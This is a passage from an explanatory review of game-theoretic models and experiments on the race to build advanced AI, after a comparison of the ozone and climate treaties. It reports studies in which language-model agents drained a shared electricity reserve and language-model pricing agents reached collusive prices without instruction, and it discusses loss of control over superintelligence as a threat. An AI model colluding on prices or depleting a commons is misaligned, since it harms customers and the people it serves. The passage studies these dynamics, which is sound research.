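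Climate agreements have achieved much less. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for developed countries, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew without penalty. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each sets its own target. The United States left it for the second time in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme reported in 2025 that global greenhouse gas emissions had risen by 2.3% in 2024, to the equivalent of 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. It also reported that projected warming had fallen since 2015, though it is hard to know how much of the fall is due to the agreement rather than to cheaper solar panels and batteries.

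Cost seems to be the most important difference between banning CFCs and giving up fossil fuels. Barrett argues that the benefits of banning CFCs were so large compared with the costs that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one, so the gains from cooperation were small. Only a few companies made CFCs, and they found substitutes. Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, and a country that gives them up bears the cost itself while most of the benefit goes to others.

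The Montreal Protocol still had to bring in poorer countries and stop factories from moving to countries outside it. It paid for much of the poorer countries' transition and restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. Such a restriction has little effect when a treaty has few members, but staying out becomes expensive once most of a country's trading partners have joined. *Earth stewardship* describes this as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. The Kyoto Protocol had no similar trade restriction. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a climate club whose members would give one another trade benefits. The European Union's carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement, which began to apply in 2026, is a partial step toward this.

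CFCs were also easier to monitor, though this probably explains less of the contrast. In 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell. But governments can also estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from the fuel it burns. They know who is emitting it but have no easy way to make them stop. Threats to cut off trade are also less credible when the countries making them depend on the fuel, steel and cement they would lose.

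The ozone treaty has also been useful for the climate. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs as well, and more than 160 have since ratified the amendment. As with CFCs, affordable substitutes exist, and the agreement provides for limits on trade with countries that stay out.

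## Is the race to build advanced AI a trap of this kind?

The companies and governments trying to build advanced AI can talk, sign agreements and monitor one another. Which of these would slow them down depends on the kind of game they are in. Commentators usually call it a race, a contest in which reaching a goal before rivals brings a large reward, so contestants sacrifice something else, such as safety, for speed. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any mental work that people can do, or superintelligence, which would far exceed people at it. The main danger is that developers lose control of such a system, which could lead to human extinction. No developer wants that, and many have warned about it, so the outcome would be foreseen but unintended.

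### A race that somebody always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later ones start from. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

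A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both choose safety level s, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, and winning is worth s more to it than losing. But in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now one point higher. The gain and the loss balance when s = 1/2, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If both teams had taken every precaution, each would still have won half the time, with no risk of disaster, and its expected payoff would have been 0.5 instead of 0.25.

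For n teams, the equilibrium level of safety is

s = µ/(en)

up to the maximum of 1. Five teams of the same kind choose 20% safety and run an 80% risk of disaster. Less enmity helps a great deal. Two teams with e = 0.5 take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowing more about each other makes the teams less safe. Suppose both teams learn each other's capability before choosing how safe to be, and the stronger team is ahead by 0.1. If it chose 50% safety, the weaker team could overtake it by choosing just under 40%. To prevent this, the stronger team lowers its safety to 10%. The weaker team could then catch up only by taking no precautions, and would gain nothing by doing so. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when the teams know nothing.

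Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but an extra team can slightly reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to one another. They also can't agree to build nothing, because the model assumes that one of them always wins. So the model shows how a race erodes safety, but not whether the rivals could have avoided one.

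### When does it pay to build alone?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, describes a game in which the players can refuse to build. Two players, such as the United States and China or two companies, each choose to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, nothing changes and both get 0. The winner of the race gains W, and the other player loses W. If either builds, there is a probability q of a disaster in which each player loses D. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first.

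A player who builds alone can expect

(1 − q)W − qD

This is more than the 0 from mutual pausing only if

q < W/(W + D)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The table shows A's payoffs on either side of it, with W = 1 and D = 9.

| | Risk of disaster 5% | Risk of disaster 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
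| Only B builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5%, A and B each do better by building, whether or not the other builds, even though both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each does best by doing the same as the other, and both do best if both pause, so the game is a stag hunt.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued online that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. He reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but whoever builds a superintelligence that works has won, and the loser can't retaliate. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%. By the formula, a threshold of 50% is right only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Above the threshold, building alone is a bad bet even without the threat of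 retaliation.

In a stag hunt, however, the players still have to trust each other. If p is the probability that B pauses, A should pause only if

p > (1 − q)W/(qD)

If the risk of disaster is 20%, A needs to be more than 44% confident. At 11%, A needs to be 90% confident, and at exactly 10%, A would have to be certain. So when the risk is just above 10%, a small doubt would undo an agreement that neither side wants to break. The essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part of such a treaty.

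It also points out that the harm from losing does not affect the threshold, because a player who builds alone can't lose to the other. But that harm does affect how much trust A needs. If it were 5 instead of 1, A would need 71% confidence at a 20% risk, rather than 44%. A government that dreads defeat therefore has more reason to race, even though it is still in a stag hunt.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

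The model gives mutual pausing a payoff of 0, as if nobody gave anything up by waiting. One reader of the essay objected that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. If a working AI brings everyone, including the loser, an extra benefit of 1, then below a 10% risk both players prefer racing to pausing together, so the race is not a trap for them. Between 10% and 18% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 18% they are in a stag hunt.

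These figures are for a permanent pause. A pause of a few years would only delay the benefits, and it might lower q if researchers used the time well. For a leader who expects to die before the pause ends, though, a delay may be little different from a loss.

Unequal chances of winning don't change the threshold for building alone, but they can make one side unwilling to agree to a mutual pause. If A has an 80% chance of winning and the risk is 5%, A gets 0.12 from a race and 0 from a mutual pause, so A prefers to race. B gets −1.02 from the race and would much rather pause.

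Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine unequal rivals more closely. In their model, a country that puts safety first handicaps itself but may still finish first, while racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the countries are nearly level and fear each other's victory more than a catastrophe, both race. If they fear catastrophe enough, both pause, though for some values only if they trust each other. There is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the leader is likely to win anyway and the laggard sees its only chance. (People who fell behind were also more inclined to take risks in the laboratory race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).)

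Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, but the group concedes that the conditions for it currently look limited. They expect those conditions to improve as fear of losing control spreads.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the players agree about q. Suppose A puts the risk at 5% and B at 20%. A will build regardless of what B does. B would prefer that neither built, but B can see that A will, and estimates that building too is better than being left behind (−1.8 rather than −2.6). So both build, though only A is optimistic, just as the loyal robber confessed once he could see the other's payoffs.

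According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, Amodei's and Musk's estimates are at or above the threshold, but Altman's may be below it. The more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one has an estimate below the threshold.

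### Does the shared danger cancel out?

Researchers who model the rivalry between the United States and China have also disagreed about which game describes it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries sabotage each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should expect a race for it to be extremely dangerous, because racing could provoke a war between great powers or end in loss of control over the AI.

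Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. It becomes a coordination game once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan (2025) objects in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this describes players who have not yet started. Once a rival is racing, Tan argues, the size of the disaster makes no difference to a player's decision.

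The table above shows why. If B builds and the risk is 20%, the danger reduces A's expected payoff by 1.8 whether A builds or not. It therefore doesn't affect A's decision, which depends only on comparing an even chance of winning with certain defeat. A would still build if D were 9,000. Tan calls the range of conditions in which rivals deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this region because it lowers the expected payoff from deployment without making anyone wait. For the same reason, Tan expects that smaller accidents would not stop the race.

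Tan's remedies follow from this. Liability that falls only on the developer that causes the harm does not cancel out, because a developer can avoid it by waiting. Sharing the prize with the loser also helps, because a developer then loses less by coming second.

The cancellation is correct, but it depends on two premises. One is that B will build its AI no matter what A does, which an agreement would be meant to change. The other is that A's AI adds nothing to the danger. The essay also assumes this, on the grounds that the first superintelligence could stop any later one.

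Suppose instead that each AI has its own independent 20% chance of causing a disaster. If both players build, the risk is 36%, and A gets −3.24. If A pauses while B builds, A gets −2.6. So A should pause even if B doesn't. With these payoffs, this holds whenever each AI's risk is above about 11%, and the players then need neither trust nor enforcement. Whether a second superintelligence would add to the danger therefore matters more than one would expect from the dispute over the dilemma and the stag hunt, and it hasn't been tested because nobody has built a superintelligence.

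### Two firms that can respond to each other

Real developers can revise their decisions. In September 2026, as leading AI companies debated slowing down, Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models two firms. Each firm can change speed at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed, and can see how far the other has got. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

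Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. Here it means that both firms keep level with safety research, and so run no risk. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow when it develops at full speed, and β the rate at which they shrink when its rival does. In the simplest version, the risk is the same however far AI is ahead of safety research. The outcome then depends on how that risk compares with two cutoffs:

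- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens is not.

Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and safety research advances at half speed. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year.

The lower cutoff is what the firms gain by racing together. If both go twice as fast as safety research, each one's profits grow by an extra 5% a year (half of 20%, minus half of 10%). If the annual risk of disaster is 3%, both are better off racing, and neither would keep to an agreement to pace. The firms do not regret this outcome, so it is not a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders would regret it, because they share the disaster but not the profits.

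The upper cutoff is what a firm loses by slowing down alone. A firm with a small lead over a rival that always races can slow to the speed of safety research until the rival catches up. During that time, it avoids the risk but gives up 10% a year in growth, so slowing down is worthwhile if the risk is above 10% a year.

Between the two cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Their ability to respond to each other turns the race into something like a stag hunt, much as repetition did with the prisoner's dilemma. In the simplest pacing agreement, both firms pace until one starts racing, and then both race permanently.

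Below the lower cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh's proof that every equilibrium is a permanent race also requires the firms to discount the future heavily. With the figures above, the discount rate and the risk would have to add up to more than 50% a year. Otherwise, the firms might still manage some pattern slower than a permanent race, though not permanent pacing.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety research advances at three-quarters of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 2.5% and 5%, because the firms give up less growth by staying level with it. If both firms are slightly ahead of safety research, they stop and wait for it, but if they are too far ahead, it is too late to start pacing. They keep racing because the wait would be long and their existing AI would remain dangerous in the meantime.

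Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company's most advanced AI is often one it has not yet released, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. A firm that breaks an agreement can then build up a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival responds at full speed. Between the cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. No delay is short enough below the lower cutoff, while any delay is compatible with pacing above the upper one. With the same figures, a discount rate of 15% and a risk of 6% a year, the longest workable delay is about two years. It rises to about eight years if the risk is 8%. If growth, discounting and risk were all ten times as fast, as they might be in AI, the two-year limit would fall to about two and a half months.

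Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can use the knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed later and use it to punish a rival that races ahead. Rivals know this, so they have less reason to race ahead. Real developers make new decisions all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation. But it assumes that firms know exactly how large the risk is, and a firm that believed the risk was 3% would not keep to an agreement with one that believed it was 8%.

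### More firms, and what drives them

Both of these models provide only limited evidence about the effect of the number of competitors, since one has no option to stop and the other has just two firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled an industry in which firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When the same pool is split among more firms, they move resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

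Above a critical market size, the firms race even though each expects reaching AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. This is the same cancellation that Tan describes. Below the critical size, giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of those resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms.

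Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much of the danger comes from the commercial prize for leading and how much from each company bearing only part of the risk it creates. In the model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate the engineering work of AI development and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

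Gan takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the companies use half of their computing power for this research, get through the period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they would take 69 months and face a 6% chance. The table shows the effect of removing only one of the two causes.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
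|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 75% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each company counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the prize first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the companies first take into account all the danger they add, removing the prize closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%.

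The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. Each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger from its own research, so any private reason to hurry, including the prize, weighs three times as much against that danger as it would if the company counted all of it. With either cause alone, the companies would spend only a few percent of their computing power on capability research.

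These percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. Gan set the strength of the prize to whatever would make companies spend half of their computing power on research, which almost guarantees that the prize accounts for a large share. If the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25% rather than 75%, the prize's average share falls to 44%, and the shared danger becomes the larger cause. Below about 12%, no prize of this kind would make the companies race that fast, so the split can't be calculated. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, though these are not estimates for a race at full speed.

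The direction of the results is easier to trust. With two companies the chance of catastrophe is 53%, and with four it is 81%. Each company has the same computing power as before, so the increase does not come from splitting a fixed pool among more companies, as it does for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If one of three companies alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

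Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by a single firm. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to more safety leads its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of what the companies stand to gain, and by speeding up if it is small. A company that hopes to lead by example therefore needs to know more about its rivals' motives than it is likely to know.

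### Is it really a race?

In all these models, the winner gets a prize. The researcher Katja Grace doubts that going fast is in the developers' own interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she separates the claim that developers are racing from the claim that their situation rewards racing, which people often treat as one. Developers could be racing by mistake, just as chess champions could compete fiercely when all the prizes are for checkers.

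She compares the race to build AI to a group of cities, each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do the same. Each horse may be full of treasure or soldiers. A city needs a better reason to join in than that the others are doing it.

The distinction matters because developers cite the race to justify imposing risks on everyone else and to explain why asking their rivals to stop is pointless. Both arguments hold only if the situation rewards speed. If it doesn't, a rival might stop simply because someone showed it that going faster wouldn't benefit it.

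Grace is clearly right that people can race by mistake. In the two-player model, A loses by building alone at any risk above the threshold. Whether A should also refuse when B is building depends on how the risks from their systems combine. If a disaster caused by B's system would devastate A too, and a second system would add no further risk, A gains nothing by holding back. If each system adds its own risk, A should hold back whatever B does.

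In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute that there is a prize to win, focusing mainly on the rivalry between the United States and China. The space race ended with a Moon landing, but they see no such finish line in AI. A lead would last only if the leader used it to conquer or permanently disable the other country, which is not what most people mean by winning a race.

They also argue that a company that goes faster helps its competitors, because its knowledge spreads to them. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed everyone else that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same kind.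 Companies also train their models on answers from other companies' models. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Arbel and Tokson also don't expect a lasting commercial lead, since customers can easily switch to a cheaper or better model. They acknowledge that a few countries have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, but those technologies depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy.

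If they are right, the case for restraint becomes much stronger. If the prize in the two-player model is a tenth as large, with W = 0.1 and D still 9, the threshold falls from 10% to about 1%. At a 5% risk, this changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, and A needs to be only 21% confident that B will pause in order to pause too. Gan reaches a similar conclusion about leaks. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real leaks take time and reach countries that no common rule covers.

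Their argument is weakest for AI that improves itself. Arbel and Tokson reply that such improvement would have to be exponential to produce a lasting lead, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would probably prevent that. But a short lead may be enough. In Gan's scenario, AI covers the second half of the distance to surpassing human scientists in about three months. DeepSeek's four months would then have been too long. Nobody knows whether progress will be that fast, so a government can't be sure that the prize is small.

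A race can also become real because people believe in it. The White House opens its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Arbel and Tokson warn that such a belief may come true by setting off a security dilemma between the United States and its rival. They present this as a danger of talking about a race, but it is also a reply to their title, because a country that is late to notice its rival racing is in danger even if the rival had no good reason to race.

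Suppose both governments know the prize is only 0.1 and put the risk of disaster at 5%, but each thinks the other believes the prize is 1. Each then expects the other to build whatever happens. A gets −0.45 by building too and about −0.55 by pausing, so A builds, and B does the same for the same reason. Each sees the other do what it predicted, and neither finds out that both would have preferred to pause. Their predictions are self-fulfilling, unlike a forecast at El Farol, which turned out wrong if everyone believed it.

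The governments could escape the trap by convincing each other of what they really think, or by learning that a second AI would add to the danger. If each AI carried its own 5% risk, A would get about −0.88 by building alongside B, but still −0.55 by pausing while B built alone. With a prize this small, A should pause even if it is certain that B will build.

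## What do people and AI models do when they play the race?

The formal models of the AI race describe what developers would do if they worked out the consequences of racing and acted on them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people actually behave by paying pairs of strangers to play a simple race online.

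### A race between strangers

Each player runs a company developing a technology. In every round, both players choose at the same time between safe development, which moves a company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5. Unsafe development also earns more points right away. If both players are safe, each earns 1 point for the round, and if both are unsafe, each earns 2. If only one is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other 0.6.

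From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average, and nobody knows which round will be the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the players share them if they are tied.

The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who was unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything. If the players tie, both face this risk, but a player who finishes behind does not.

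The table shows how many points a player can expect if each of the two sticks to one option throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player does best by developing unsafely whatever the rival does, and neither player would be better off if both developed safely. At 60% and 90%, the race is a stag hunt, in which both players do best if both develop safely, but a player whose rival develops unsafely does better to do the same. If players had to pick one option for the whole race, safe development would be the better choice at a maximum risk of 60% only for a player at least 68% sure that the rival would also develop safely. At 90%, being 3% sure would be enough.

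Players can also change course during the race. At 90%, a player facing a rival who is always unsafe can be safe in the first round and unsafe from then on. The player then stays half a step behind for the rest of the race and earns about 17 points with no risk of a setback, compared with 7 points for staying level. So a player who calculates the payoffs should behave differently at 90% than at 60%. When Domingos and Han simulated a population in which successful strategies spread, nearly all choices were unsafe at 60% and hardly any were at 90%.

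### What people did

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 of them finished. From the second round on, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both were wrong. They expected fewer unsafe choices at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible. (The 10% version, which they added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate gap.) They also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict how often they made unsafe choices. Before the race, everyone had chosen one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a coin toss between almost nothing and a large sum, but these choices did not predict how often people were unsafe.

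The state of the race did predict unsafe choices, above all the rival's last move. If the rival had just been unsafe, the odds that a player would be unsafe in the next round more than doubled, enough to raise a 45% chance to about 65%. People who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later.

The evidence for an effect of position, which the paper's title emphasises, is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, a result that only just reached statistical significance. After a round in which the player had been unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. Domingos and Han found all these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need testing in a new experiment.

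Unlike the planners in the formal models, these people did not notice how much the maximum risk changed the value of each option, but they did respond to each other. Copying a rival's last move, as tit-for-tat does, can be a sound strategy in a repeated game. But someone could also follow that rule without forecasting anything, as a boid matches its neighbour's heading. The data can't show whether players were retaliating or imitating.

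Each person saw only one level of risk and played only one race. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people needed a dozen or more games before they took the future fully into account, so this experiment probably shows how people play before they have had practice.

The 100-point prize was worth £2, and the session took about 20 minutes. A company deciding how much to spend on safety has months to think and staff to do the calculations. These advantages may help a little, since two-person teams overbid less often than individuals in the dollar auction. The experiment is poor evidence of how often a company would skimp on safety. It is better evidence that a race can make people take risks whether or not they like risk, because that finding depends on comparisons between players rather than on the size of the prize.

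It also leaves out the danger the AI race poses to everyone else. A setback cost only the winner, so players risked only their own money. Someone who would take that risk for £2 might be more careful with other people's lives, or less careful if others bore most of the loss.

### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this game, each against a copy of itself. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and two of OpenAI's smallest models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. Most are cheap, fast models rather than their makers' strongest.

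Over the first five rounds, 56% of people's choices were unsafe. Among the AI models, the share ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Sonnet 5 at 22%, Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

Most of the models also played far more uniformly than people. A clustering program sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People's games included all eleven, while all of Opus 5's games fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, since about half of its games matched none of the patterns. Its average was almost the same as people's, but it did not respond to a rival's last move the way people did.

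The next table shows how often five of the models were unsafe at each level of risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

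The Gemini models responded to risk more than people did, and Opus 5, which is not in the table, responded the most. It was unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%, and its overall unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it was safe at 60% too. Two planners who trusted each other would do the same, because the payoff is slightly higher at 10% if both are unsafe and much higher at 60% and 90% if both are safe. Opus 5 was closer to the theory than people were, but it played against a copy of itself, which makes trust easier to justify. The result does not show what it would do against a different model, or whether it worked out the payoffs at all.

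Pham and colleagues tested whether a model could follow the game, but they used Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it could work out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and an expected payoff only 17% of the time. Changing the story around the same rules moved its share of unsafe choices from 0% to as much as a third. So a language model can produce a plausible series of moves in a game it cannot keep track of.

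Instructions had an even larger effect. When the prompt described the company's executive as risk-loving instead of cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk made almost no difference. If a company let one of these models decide how fast to go, the wording of the model's instructions could affect its decision more than the danger would.

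### More companies in the race

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, but only with the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its choices, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither became steadily more reckless as the number of rivals grew, although many of the formal models suggest they would.

This is weak evidence against those models, because each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, and adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. GPT-5.4-nano was much less cautious in these races than with a single rival, but the two sets of races were not matched, so the number of companies may not be the reason.

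### A reserve that the agents needed later

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of an AI model a shared resource to look after, which two models racing each other don't have. Each copy manages a household that has spare electricity by day and needs more at night. After using its own battery, each household is usually 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short each night, or 11 kWh for all four. They can take this electricity from a common reserve.

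The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full, the level at which it refills fastest. The researchers varied its maximum daily refill from 13.75 kWh down to 9.17. They told each agent to keep its own household supplied for as long as the simulation lasted, and warned that heavy use could leave less for everyone later. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept the reserve healthy when it could regain at least 11 kWh. When it could regain only 9.17 kWh, they ran it down to almost nothing in 29 of 30 runs, each lasting 24 rounds. The households then had to buy electricity from the grid, and at least 93% of those purchases came in the second half of the run. At the start, each household could have closed the gap by cutting its use by less than half a kWh a night, or under 5%.

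The agents left the reserve alone when there was enough for everyone, so the wording of the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Self-interest alone doesn't explain the result either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four selfish planners in the same situation would preserve the reserve if each gave next round's supply 95% of the weight of this round's, but would drain it at 90%. The models' results resembled those of planners who used a weight of 90% to 92%.

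That does not mean the models were impatient. They may have misunderstood how the reserve refills, failed to plan, or failed to coordinate, and the experiment can't show which. When the researchers had the models reason for longer, Gemini's average shortfall fell by more than three-quarters, but the other two models did no better.

### Programs that keep prices high

Pricing agents have the opposite problem, at least for customers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite studies in which language models that set prices for competing firms reached collusive outcomes without being told to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the concern as prices above the competitive level that arise without any human plan to collude. In the bakery example, this would mean that both bakers let programs set their prices and a loaf still sold for $4.

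Evidence also comes from real firms, though it concerns pricing software in general rather than language models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews a study of German petrol stations. In places with two competitors, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This evidence deserves more weight than a laboratory game because the firms were risking their own profits and had good reason to notice if the software was costing them money.

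One likely reason programs restrain themselves on price but not on electricity is that sellers can usually see and respond to each other's prices, whereas the households could not tell who had drained the reserve. If so, whether the agents can monitor each other matters more than whether they are people or programs.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that price collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, both in theory and in laboratory experiments. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that it is also harder when the agents differ in patience, because the less patient one has more to gain from undercutting now. AI developers that want to slow down together would face the same difficulty if one of them were less patient than the others.

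### Races with spies and treaties

Unlike the households, players in a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising can negotiate, sign treaties, inspect each other, spy and attack. Teams play the United States, China and large technology companies. Each turn, they decide what policies to pursue and what AI research to fund, and they can keep some of these decisions secret. A facilitator works out the results, often with dice.

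*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In at least ten of the games, more than half of the players worked on developing or governing AI.

The companies usually ended up racing. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it themselves. Near the end, the facilitator almost always asked a team about to release its most powerful AI whether it wanted to wait, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, a danger that most of the formal models leave out.

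Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. Cooperation usually came about when a government took over its companies or partnered with them. Outcomes were best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification. Deals drafted in a hurry at the end tended to collapse.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think that each side needs a guarantee that it will keep its own system of government whoever finishes first. In the two-player model of building or pausing, a credible guarantee would make coming second less harmful, so each side would need less trust in the other to pause.

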